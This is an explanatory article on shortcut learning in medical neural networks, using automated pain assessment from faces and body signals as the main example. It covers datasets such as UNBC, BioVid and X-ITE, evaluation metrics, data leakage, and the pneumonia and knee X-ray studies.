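# Shortcut features in accurate neural networks for clinical decisions, with pain assessment as the main example

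## Reading pain from faces and body signals

Automated pain assessment uses software to estimate how much pain a person is in. The software analyses video of the face, body signals such as heart activity and sweating, or both. Most recent systems use neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples instead of following rules written by people.

A neural network can score well on its test data by responding to the lighting of a recording session or the equipment behind a patient's head instead of signs of pain. Its accuracy then falls in a hospital where those details are different. The same problem affects networks that read X-rays and photographs of skin. It is particularly hard to deal with in pain assessment because the patients who would benefit most from the software cannot tell anyone when it is wrong.

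### Patients who cannot report their pain

Clinicians usually assess pain by asking the patient to pick a number from 0 to 10 or mark a point on a line (a visual analogue scale). Viderman, Kalikanov and colleagues (2026) write in *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* that this method fails for infants, people with Alzheimer's disease, patients on a ventilator and unconscious patients.

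Staff assess pain in these patients by observing them and scoring what they see. Fang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models*, mention the Behavioral Pain Scale, a separate scale for advanced dementia and the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale. Most scales cover facial expression, vocal sounds and body language, and some add vital signs. But the score depends on the observer. Othman, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression*, cite evidence that the observer's relationship to the patient and the patient's attractiveness can influence the judgement. Gkikas (2024), in *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning*, adds racial and cultural beliefs to these influences. A nurse also cannot watch one patient all day. Underestimating and overestimating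 pain can both lead to harm. Fang and colleagues list raised blood pressure and heart rate among the effects of undertreated pain, and nausea, constipation and eventually addiction among the effects of overtreatment.

Software could watch patients continuously and apply one rule to everybody, but it would still need something to learn from. Viderman and colleagues see a central difficulty with patients who cannot report pain, because developers then lose the reference standard for training and checking the system. Several of the newborn datasets surveyed by Fang and colleagues use observers' scores on the Neonatal Infant Pain Scale as labels. A network trained on those labels learns to imitate the observers, presumably including their biases.

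### Action Units, the PSPI score and body signals

Facial expression is the behaviour that researchers in this field have studied most. They describe it with the Facial Action Coding System, which breaks every expression down into Action Units (AUs). *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)* (Cascella, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) defines AUs as the smallest facial muscle movements that an observer can see. Each AU has a number, and coders or software can grade its intensity from 0 to 5, the scale given in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026).

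A few Action Units tend to appear during pain. The Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity (PSPI) combines them into one number. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *DeepFaceLIFT*, give the formula:

PSPI = AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43

AU4 lowers the brow. AU6 raises the cheeks and AU7 tightens the eyelids. AU9 wrinkles the nose and AU10 raises the upper lip. AU43 closes the eyes and is scored only as 0 or 1, so the highest possible score is 5 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 16.

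A face with AU4 = 2, AU6 = 3, AU7 = 1, AU9 = 0, AU10 = 2 and AU43 = 1 scores 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8, because the formula adds AU4, the larger of AU6 and AU7, the larger of AU9 and AU10, and AU43. AU7 could therefore rise from 1 to 3 without changing the score. The score describes muscle movement, so 8 out of a possible 16 doesn't mean the person feels half of the worst possible pain. A disgusted face can score points too.

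Body signals can register pain that doesn't show on the face. Pain activates the sympathetic nervous system, which drives the "fight or flight" response, raising the heart rate and making the skin sweat. An electrocardiogram records heart activity, and electrodes on the skin detect sweating as a change in conductance. Other electrodes measure muscle tension, such as near the eyebrows. All of these signals measure pain only indirectly. Viderman and colleagues distinguish pain from nociception, the nervous system's encoding of harmful stimuli, and note that either can occur without the other. A signal that closely follows the stimulus may therefore still be a poor measure of what the patient feels.

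### Three datasets, and what their labels stand for

Much of the research uses a handful of public datasets. One, the UNBC-McMaster Shoulder Pain Expression Archive, contains video of 25 adults with pain in one shoulder. Range-of-motion tests provoked the pain, with either the patient or somebody else moving the arm. Liu and colleagues count 200 video sequences and 48,398 frames. Every frame has a PSPI score. Every sequence also has an observer's rating from 0 to 5 and the patient's own rating from 0 to 10, so there are tens of thousands of labels for facial movement but only 200 for reported pain. The frames are also far from independent, because they all show the same 25 people.

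The BioVid Heat Pain Database contains data from healthy volunteers, 87 in the usual version. *ospEDA* (2026) describes the protocol, in which a heating device on the right arm caused the pain. The experimenters set four heat levels for each person. The lowest was the point where the heat first stung, the highest was the most the person could tolerate, and the other two were a third and two thirds of the way between. Each level was applied 20 times for five seconds, with pauses of 8 to 12 seconds. The label is the heat level (or "no pain"), regardless of facial expression.

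Faces often showed little reaction. For this reason, *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) follows earlier work in dropping the three lower pain levels, so the task is only to distinguish "no pain" from the highest level. It also cuts the first two seconds of each highest-level clip, before an expression typically appears. Results on this reduced task provide little evidence about performance on milder pain.

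X-ITE adds electrical stimulation to heat, with three intensities of each. Othman and colleagues used recordings of 127 healthy adults aged 18 to 50. Before the main session, participants rated trial stimuli on a numeric scale, and the experimenters used those ratings to choose each person's intensities. They then applied each intensity of each type 30 times, which gave 26,454 seven-second clips, including periods without stimulation. X-ITE also has sound, heart, muscle and skin-conductance recordings. Othman and colleagues point out that the dataset includes nobody from the vulnerable groups described above.

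None of these labels measures felt pain directly. Stimulus strength describes what was applied to the skin, PSPI scores facial movements, and a self-report is what the person chose to say. The three disagree fairly often. Liu and colleagues cite many studies that found only a low correlation between facial expression and self-report. Their own best model, which used facial landmarks from the UNBC videos, differed from the patient's rating by an average of 2.18 points on a 0 to 10 scale. In X-ITE, some participants showed no reaction even to strong stimulation. Others may have claimed a low tolerance during calibration to avoid severe pain, in which case the "severe" label on their clips is wrong.

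Othman and colleagues also tested how well people could read pain from these faces. Two trained observers sorted a tenth of the clips into seven classes (no pain, and three intensities each of heat and electricity) and got 21.1% right, where guessing gives about 14%. Neither was a caregiver, and two people are a small sample, but the low score suggests that the labels may not match what the faces show. If a network scored 90% on this task from facial video alone, it would be sensible to check what in the video it was using besides facial expression.

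### How a network turns an image into a score

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives an image as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. These sums form a new map, with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of contrast. Later layers take these maps as input and can respond to larger structures, such as a crease between the brows or the corner of a pillow.

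Othman and colleagues, for example, used a small CNN. They took three frames from each clip, converted them to grey, shrank them to 96 by 96 pixels and stacked them as the red, green and blue channels of one picture, so movement between frames shows up as colour. The network has six convolution layers, with 16 maps in each of the first two, 32 in each of the next two and 64 in each of the last two. Each layer sets its negative values to zero. After the second and fourth layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 patch and roughly halves the width and height of the maps. The network then averages each of the 64 final maps to a single number. Further layers combine these numbers into seven outputs, one for each class, which add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the highest output.

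During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over many passes through the data. The label is the only feedback, and nobody marks which pixels are related to pain.

A cue is any feature that the network could use. Suppose a hospital films patients in pain on a recovery ward and pain-free volunteers in an office. A lowered brow is a target feature because it reflects pain, the condition being assessed. The hospital bed's rail is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in these recordings but does not reflect pain. A network that relied on the rail would classify every patient in a bed with a rail as being in pain.

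### What the performance figures mean

Accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is misleading when one answer is rare. For example, *Beyond the Fold* (2026), which compares Action Unit datasets, reports that AU4 appears in 2.2% of frames in the UNBC data.

A detector that always outputs "absent" is right on the other 978 frames, an accuracy of 97.8%. A detector that finds 11 of the 22 frames and raises 11 false alarms is also right on 978 frames, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

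The F1 score distinguishes the two detectors. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The first detector finds no true cases, so its F1 is 0. The second has a precision and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.5.

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on where the user sets the alarm threshold, so it can be much higher. *Pain in 3D* (2025) lists two video models on the UNBC data with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.87 but F1 scores of only 0.55 and 0.59. Both models rank frames well but would still produce many misses or false alarms in use.

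These figures also depend on the test data. A held-out test uses data from the same source as the training data that the developers kept out of training. If they split the data by image, the same person can appear in both the training set and the test set, and a network can raise its score by recognising that person. A patient-level split prevents this by putting all of a person's images in one set or the other.

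Data leakage, such as having images of the same person in both the training and test sets, inflates test scores by widely varying amounts. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia images, one model's AUC was 0.920 with a random split by image and 0.880 when the sets shared no person. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* (2022) found a far larger effect on one dataset of eye scans, where splitting by image raised the Matthews correlation coefficient (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) by 0.43. The study closest to pain assessment is *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (Varanka, Li and colleagues, 2022), which examined brief, faint facial expressions and found that some models performed about as well as a random classifier once the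 leaks were fixed.

A patient-level split would not expose the bed-rail shortcut, however, because the new test patients lie in the same beds. Detecting it requires an external test on data from another dataset, hospital or patient group.

### How well current systems do

Cascella and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of facial pain recognition in adults and found accuracies from about 70% to over 90%. Viderman and colleagues reviewed 47 studies, which also covered brain and body signals, and found that detection models often exceeded 85% to 90% accuracy. Both groups warn about small samples and weak external validation.

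It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy would hold in a stricter test. Cascella and colleagues list one video model at 79.9% on BioVid and another above 94%, but their summary table has no column for how the developers divided the data. They also list a network with 98.8% accuracy on a two-class UNBC task and 78% in a cross-dataset test on BioVid. Shortcuts may explain part of that drop, but so may the change in labels, since BioVid clips count as painful even when the face does not move.

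The same review also covers studies of patients, including a model with an AUC of 0.93 on the faces of 155 people after stomach surgery and a multicentre study of surgical patients that did carry out external validation. The word "external" needs checking, though, because *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients* uses it for a validation at the same single hospital as the rest of the study, which is closer to a held-out test.

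Accuracy is much lower when models are tested on people they were not trained on and the task has more than two classes. On the seven X-ITE classes, Othman and colleagues' best model reached only 27.8%, though it did better than the two observers.

AI4Pain is a newer dataset of 65 people who received electrical stimulation, with a fixed split of 41 people for training, 12 for validation and 12 for testing. The task is to distinguish no pain, low pain and high pain. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.00% accuracy on the test set from video alone, the best among the methods it compares. Earlier results range from 40.10% for a video baseline to 55.69% for a system that adds a measure of blood oxygen in the brain. Guessing among three equally common classes would give 33%.

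The ranking of the leading methods probably means little. The ReFace configuration that scored 56.00% on the 12 test people scored 45.00% on the 12 validation people, and that gap is many times larger than the gap between first and second place. Gkikas and colleagues did not test whether their result holds over repeated runs. They also trained a version on only the lower left quarter of the face, which reached 55.67%. That quarter contains no eyebrow, so the network lost almost no accuracy without AU4 (brow lowering), the first term in the PSPI formula. The mouth and cheek may well carry enough information about pain to make up for its absence, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether they did.

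## How an accurate network comes to depend on a shortcut

Training changes the weight on every cue that helps lower a network's average error, whether or not the cue has anything to do with pain. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions. They attribute shortcuts to a feature in the data that happens to predict the label, combined with a training method that picks up any feature good enough to separate the classes. They also argue that several problems with separate names, including the Clever Hans effect, are the same problem. The Clever Hans effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

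### How training sets the weights

A network that classifies clips as "pain" or "no pain" computes a score s for each clip and converts it into a probability of pain, p = 1/(1 + e^−s). The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a painful clip and −ln(1 − p) for a pain-free one. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69 for either kind of clip, while a probability of 0.99 for a pain-free clip gives an error of 4.61. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average error.

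To keep the algebra short, suppose the score is a weighted sum of cues, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Each cue x is +1 when it points to pain and −1 when it points to no pain. Each training step then changes a cue's weight in proportion to the average of (y − p) × x over all the clips, where y is 1 for a painful clip and 0 for a pain-free one.

At the start every weight is zero, so p is 0.5 for every clip. A clip adds +0.5 to the average if the cue agrees with the label and −0.5 if it disagrees. If the cue agrees in a fraction a of the clips, the average is a − 0.5. The first update therefore leaves a cue's weight at zero if the cue is right half the time, and changes it otherwise, regardless of what the cue means.

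### A lighting cue that beats the face

A hypothetical hospital films most painful procedures in a brightly lit treatment room and most pain-free patients in a dimmer ward. Half of the clips show pain. The face indicates the correct label in 80% of clips, and the lighting does so in 95%. The two cues are independent given the label, so among clips with the same label, the lighting is no more likely to be right when the face is right.

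The first training step raises the face weight by 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 and the lighting weight by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Training then continues until the average error stops falling, and we can calculate the final weights for this problem. A face that points to pain is four times as likely in a painful clip as in a pain-free one (0.80/0.20), and bright lighting is 19 times as likely (0.95/0.05). These ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, so their logarithms add. The best weights are therefore ln 4 = 1.39 for the face and ln 19 = 2.94 for the lighting.

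When the face indicates pain and the lighting doesn't, the score is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, and the classifier outputs "no pain". It follows the lighting whenever the two conflict. That is the correct policy on this data, because the cues conflict in 23 out of 100 clips and the lighting is right in 19 of those 23.

The classifier's accuracy therefore equals the accuracy of the lighting, wherever it is used:

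| Setting | Lighting agrees with label | Classifier | Face alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, same hospital | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Hospital where lighting is unrelated to pain | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Hospital where the link is reversed | 5% | 5% | 80% |

The face still affects how confident the classifier is, so the AUC is about 0.65 where lighting is unrelated to pain, compared with about 0.98 in the first hospital. An AUC of 0.65 suggests a weak but working pain detector, even though the classifier's yes-or-no answers are no better than chance.

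### Why a held-out test gives no warning

The held-out clips come from the same two rooms, so the lighting also matches their labels 95% of the time. A developer comparing the two classifiers on these clips would discard the one that uses only the face, because it scores 15 points lower. Splitting the data by patient wouldn't help, for the same reason as with the bed rail.

Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Three rules separate these images: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and the location. A test on similar images can't distinguish the rules, because all three give the right answers. Their small network had learned location, and it did no better than guessing when they moved the objects.

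Relying on a shortcut differs from overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training data and does badly on new data. Testing on held-out data reveals overfitting, and developers routinely stop training when the held-out score stops improving. Stopping then does not prevent a network from relying on a cue that also works on the held-out data.

The test set does contain the information needed to catch the lighting shortcut. The classifier's only errors are on the 5% of clips where the lighting suggests the wrong label, and it gets all of those wrong. A developer who had recorded the lighting for every clip could see this by checking those clips separately, but would first have to suspect the lighting.

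### Why some cues win over others

In the example, the network relies on the lighting because it predicts the label better than the face does. A real network may also rely on a cue because it is easier to compute. Researchers call the tendency to learn simple patterns before complex ones simplicity bias. A change in room lighting alters nearly every pixel, so a network's first layer can detect it, while detecting a lowered brow takes several layers. A network could presumably come to rely on lighting even if the face predicted pain slightly better.

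Learning an easy cue first also slows the learning of other cues. The push on a weight depends on the remaining error, y − p, which shrinks once one cue explains most of the labels. In the lighting example, the push on the face weight starts at 0.30. If the lighting weight had already reached 2.94 while the face weight was still zero, the push would be only 0.057, less than a fifth as strong. If the lighting cue were always right, the push would shrink towards zero. Geirhos and colleagues argue more generally that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

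A network's design and training settings also affect whether it comes to depend on a shortcut. Convolution makes location harder to use, and Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the shortcut in the star and moon pictures. They also cite evidence that a high learning rate (the size of each weight change) favours simple patterns shared by many examples, while a low one makes complex patterns and memorisation easier. Many networks also start from weights learned on an earlier task. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which covers tests for shortcuts in medical imaging, warns that any shortcut in those weights can pass to every task built on them.

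Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, looked for the layer where a shortcut appears. They mainly used prediction depth, which measures how many layers an image must pass through before the network's final answer is settled. Across several shortcuts, datasets and network designs, they found correlations between a shortcut's visual complexity, the depth at which it appears and how much the network relies on it. The effect of the learning rate was less clear.

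In a follow-up experiment, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) measured this reliance in networks trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from 2,914 chest X-rays (*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*). They added an artificial shortcut to the images and varied how strongly it correlated with the diagnosis. The shortcut was either faint noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. In the test images, it appeared equally often with and without the disease.

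They then compared how many of the true cases the network found when the shortcut matched the pattern from training and when it contradicted it. A gap of 0 means that the shortcut made no difference. A gap of 1 means that the network found every case with the shortcut and none without it. With ordinary training, the average gaps were:

| Link between shortcut and diagnosis in training | Noise | Square, fixed place | Square, random place |
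|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 85% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 0.423 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

Reliance grew with the strength of the link, and even the 75% link had a clear effect. At the same strength, the network relied less on the moving square than on the fixed one, which fits the idea that networks rely more on easier cues. Results from the internal layers also fit this idea. When Boland and colleagues attached small classifiers to the layers of networks trained with a 100% link, the noise made the classifiers on the earliest layers overconfident, while the squares had little effect until later layers.

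The noise column needs caution because noise also damages the image. In the same experiment on photographs of skin lesions, a network that had never seen noise in training had a gap of 0.409, larger than the 0.253 gap of the network trained with a 75% link. Part of a gap like this comes from lost detail rather than a learned shortcut.

A shortcut may also cause a network to lose target features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, added patches to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs of everyday things. They identify forgetting features unrelated to the patch as a key mechanism behind the drop in accuracy, and suggest simplicity bias as a possible reason. If the same happens in pain networks, one that had learned the lighting would lack a good face detector to use in a hospital with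 different lighting. Experiments on these photographs alone don't establish that it does, but it would explain why some networks lose so much accuracy when a shortcut disappears.

### Few people and many frames

The lighting in the example correlates with pain because of how the hospital works. In a small dataset, a cue can also correlate with pain by chance.

Suppose a study films 25 patients, each of whom is either in pain or free of pain for the whole recording. Glasses, a beard or a poster on the wall stay the same throughout a recording, so each of these features matches a patient's pain label for either the whole recording or none of it. For a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to pain, whether it matches each patient's label is like a coin toss. The chance that it matches for at least 20 of the 25 patients, and so does as well as the face in the example, is about 0.2%. But a network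 can compute thousands of features, and among 1,000 unrelated ones, about two would match that well. With 250 patients, practically none of the 1,000 would match the label for 80% of patients.

Filming for longer doesn't help. At 2,000 frames per patient, the study would have 50,000 images but still only 25 independent cases. The UNBC-McMaster archive also has many frames from few patients. Study design can reduce the problem. BioVid applied every heat level to every participant, so a beard can't predict the label there.

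In principle, a patient-level split catches this kind of shortcut, because a poster that matched the training patients' labels by luck would match new patients' labels only by chance. But the test set has to be large enough. If the study held out five of its patients, an unrelated feature would still be right for at least four of them 19% of the time.

Reviewers in a neighbouring field treat small samples as a warning sign of shortcut learning. *Non-Invasive Blood Glucose Monitoring Using Machine Learning and Optical Approaches* (2026) rates 37 studies for this risk. A study counts as high risk if, for example, it reports near-perfect accuracy from fewer than ten participants and has no confirmed external test on separate people. The reviewers set the cut-offs themselves, and a high rating doesn't prove that a system used a shortcut.

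More data removes shortcuts that arise by chance, but not systematic ones. In a million clips from the hospital in the example, the lighting would still indicate the right answer 95% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues also report that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear when a dataset grows.

### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

The best-known medical demonstration of a shortcut used far more data than any pain study has. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

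In one study, researchers trained a CNN on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, with a patient-level split, and kept all the Indiana images for an external test. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals it came from. The same network had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined figure is higher than both because it includes comparisons between the two hospitals. When a random X-ray with pneumonia is paired with a random one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH in roughly 73% of cases. Anyone who knows the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a model that ranked X-rays only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it had an AUC of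 0.861.

The hospital was also easy to recognise. Zech and colleagues trained a separate CNN to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. Covering the token wouldn't have hidden the hospital, because most of the image contained other clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the CNN could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of 36 regions, on average.

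This shows only that the pneumonia network could have used the hospital to make its predictions. To test whether such networks do this, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals, which changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. They then trained a new network on each set.

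| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals whose data it was trained on. The more the rates differed, the better it scored at those hospitals, but its scores in Indiana never improved. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

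It is less certain whether the imbalance made the networks worse in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays had a pneumonia label, so the estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced network and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the last row. Besides their equipment and patients, the hospitals also differed in their labelling standards. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two. Part of what the networks learned may therefore have been each hospital's labelling standard.

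Shortcuts can exist even within a single hospital's data. Zech and colleagues found that a CNN could correctly classify all 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they inspected the images by hand.

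An external test can miss a shortcut too, if the other hospitals share it. Doctors tend to order portable X-rays for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, so signs of a portable machine could predict pneumonia in many hospitals. A network that relied on those signs might pass the external test and still be of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient is very ill.

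### Knee X-rays that "predicted" beer drinking

A chest X-ray contains signs of pneumonia, so it is hard to tell how much of a network's score comes from the lungs. Hill, Koback and Schilling, at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, avoided this problem by training CNNs to predict things that knee X-rays should not show, namely whether people avoided drinking beer or eating refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

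The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study with several clinical centres. ZME Science reports that there were more than 25,000 images and that networks could also identify the person's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. These traits might explain the beer prediction. If men and women in the study drank different amounts of beer, or if habits varied between the centres' cities, a network that could recognise sex or site would beat chance even if beer had no effect on the knee.

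The researchers tried to remove such cues, with little success. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, blocking one cue led the networks to learn another they had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. The switch to another cue is expected from how training works, because removing the strongest cue leaves more error, and training then pushes the networks harder to use the next one.

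Predictions about beer have no medical use, but researchers also use the same X-rays to study patients' outcomes. In the earlier paper *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy and found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied significantly between centres. A network meant to predict outcomes from the joint could therefore predict them partly by recognising the centre.

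An AUC of 0.63 or 0.73 is too modest for a diagnostic test, but it matters because it should have been 0.5. Researchers who work with text have made similar checks by withholding the part of the input that contains the answer. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) lists several tasks, including reading comprehension and fact verification, where models trained on such incomplete inputs still did quite well. A score above chance on a pain dataset is equally weak evidence that a network has detected pain in the face, particularly with labels such as X-ITE's, which human observers could barely match.

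The knee researchers acknowledge that a network that can learn to recognise the clinical site when trained to do so will not necessarily use the site when trained for something else. Wong, Pegios and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Correlation Analysis*, make the same distinction for scanner models, which often leave a trace in a network's internal activations whether or not the network uses it for the final prediction. Zech and colleagues controlled how strongly the hospital predicted the disease, so they could show that their network used hospital information in its predictions. For most pain datasets, researchers have only the existing recordings, in which the lighting, the room and the people are already tied to the labels by how the original study was set up.

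## Cues other than pain in pain data and pain models

Pain datasets contain many cues that do not come from pain. Some come from the image around the face, the person's identity or the timing of the experiment. Others come from the body, because people also close their eyes when they sleep and sweat when they are nervous. Researchers have usually noticed that a network depends on such cues only after trying it on a second dataset or a live camera.

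### Pain images from one source, other images from another

Pain datasets contain few expressions other than pain and rest. Developers who want a network to distinguish pain from happiness or anger therefore often take pictures of the other expressions from elsewhere, and a picture's source then predicts its label.

Dai, Broekens and Truong (2019), in *Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics*, encountered this problem while building a pain detector for a physiotherapy robot. They combined about 3,000 UNBC frames with a PSPI of at least 3 and about 21,000 pictures from FER-2013, a collection of small grey web images showing six emotions and neutral faces. Their CNN reached about 97% accuracy, presumably at separating pain from everything else, since the same design managed only about 63% on the seven other expressions. Answering "no pain" for every image would have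 scored 87.5% on that task.

They then tried the network on a laptop camera, with people posing different expressions. It classified every expression, including posed pain, as "no pain" with a confidence of 0.9. A second version used web images from AffectNet, a larger collection, and had a precision of about 99% for pain, but it failed on the live camera in the same way.

In both training sets, every pain image came from UNBC and every other image came from the web. A network could classify nearly all of them correctly by recognising the 25 UNBC patients or the look of the UNBC video. An image of a new person in front of a laptop has neither of these cues, so such a network would classify it as "no pain".

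To find out what the network had learned, Dai and colleagues replaced the neutral web images with 3,000 pain-free UNBC frames. A network that only recognised the patients would have classified these frames as painful. This one didn't, but it still classified every live expression as "no pain". They concluded that it had learned what these 25 people look like in pain. But the other six emotions still came only from the web, so the result is equally consistent with a network that recognised the UNBC video by its sharpness or lighting and then detected whether the face was moving. The live test was a small pilot with posed expressions, so it can reveal a complete failure but can't give an error rate.

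Combining two pain datasets carries the same risk. X-ITE participants wore electrodes near the eyebrows and on the cheeks in every condition, so the electrodes can't predict the label within that dataset. If a developer combined painful X-ITE clips with pain-free clips from a dataset without facial electrodes, an electrode on the cheek would predict pain perfectly.

Even within a single dataset, images with different labels can come from different kinds of recording. Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, used only BioVid to train a network to distinguish pain, disgust and happiness. They started with VGG-Face, a network already trained to recognise people, and trained it further on BioVid frames. The pain frames came from five-second clips of the two strongest heat levels. The disgust and happiness frames came from one-minute clips in a separate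 part of the recordings, where participants looked at emotional pictures. Any difference between the two parts, such as in lighting, posture or gaze direction, could help the network separate pain from the emotions. At least 12 of the 87 people also had pain frames but no emotion frames, so their identity alone predicted the label.

In the best of five test folds, the network classified 67% of the frames correctly, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. It correctly classified 69% of the pain frames, 73% of the disgust frames and 57% of the happiness frames, and it misclassified 28% of the happiness frames as pain.

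Weitz and colleagues used two explanation methods, LRP and LIME, to see which parts of an image had influenced the result. LIME greys out patches of the image and uses the changes in the output to estimate how much each patch matters. The LRP heatmaps highlighted the eyes, nose and mouth for both pain and happiness. LIME marked part of the neck and areas outside the face in BioVid pain images, and hair in UNBC images. The areas LIME marked are worrying ones for a pain detector to use, but the paper shows only a handful of images, and explanations of a network that is wrong a third of the time are hard to interpret.

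The network could have used differences between the two parts of the recordings as a shortcut, but its errors suggest that it did not rely on them heavily. If it had, it would rarely have confused pain with happiness, yet it put 31% of the pain frames into one of the emotion classes. Recognising individuals would not have helped much either, because the sizes of the test classes are exact multiples of the number of frames per person, which suggests that the data were split by patient.

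### Movement and other emotions

A network trained and tested only on faces in pain or at rest can score well without distinguishing pain from other expressions. Before trying CNNs, Dai and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on the strengths of six Action Units, measured with OpenFace. It reached 85% accuracy using 3,000 painful and 3,000 pain-free UNBC frames, although the same people could appear in both training and test data. On the live camera, it classified every frame with facial movement as pain. The pain-free training frames showed still, neutral faces, so detecting movement was enough to do well. Dai and colleagues argue that many of the high accuracies published for UNBC probably measure movement detection. Their pilot can't establish that for other models, but any model trained on similar data could use the same shortcut.

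The classifier improved when it was trained on the UNBC pain frames together with the seven kinds of AffectNet images. Its precision for pain was 88.4%, and it was the only one of the models that recognised posed pain on the live camera. The CNN had failed after training on the same images. The likely reason is that the classifier used six Action Unit values, which contain little information about lighting, image quality or identity, while the CNN used the pixels, which contain all of it. However, any error in the Action Unit software carries over to the classifier's pain score.

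Other emotions also enter through the labels. A smile often raises the cheeks (AU6), and if AU6 has a strength of 3 and every other unit in the PSPI formula is 0, the PSPI is 3. Dai and colleagues would have counted that frame as painful. Othman and colleagues repeat earlier advice to avoid PSPI for this reason, and because it can rise and fall as the muscles tense and relax even when the pain is constant, and can be zero while a person is in pain. A network trained on PSPI learns to reproduce these errors. Testing it on new patients doesn't expose them if the test labels are also PSPI scores, because predicting pain from a smile that scores 3 then counts as correct.

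When labels are based on the stimulus, some clips labelled as painful show no facial reaction, and a network can fit these only through other cues or memorisation. Othman and colleagues addressed this by duplicating the X-ITE training clips that an initial model had classified with some confidence, assuming that these showed a visible reaction. This improved results on the unmodified test clips. But if the initial model relied on a shortcut, it would also be confident about clips that contain the shortcut, and duplicating those clips would strengthen the new model's reliance on it.

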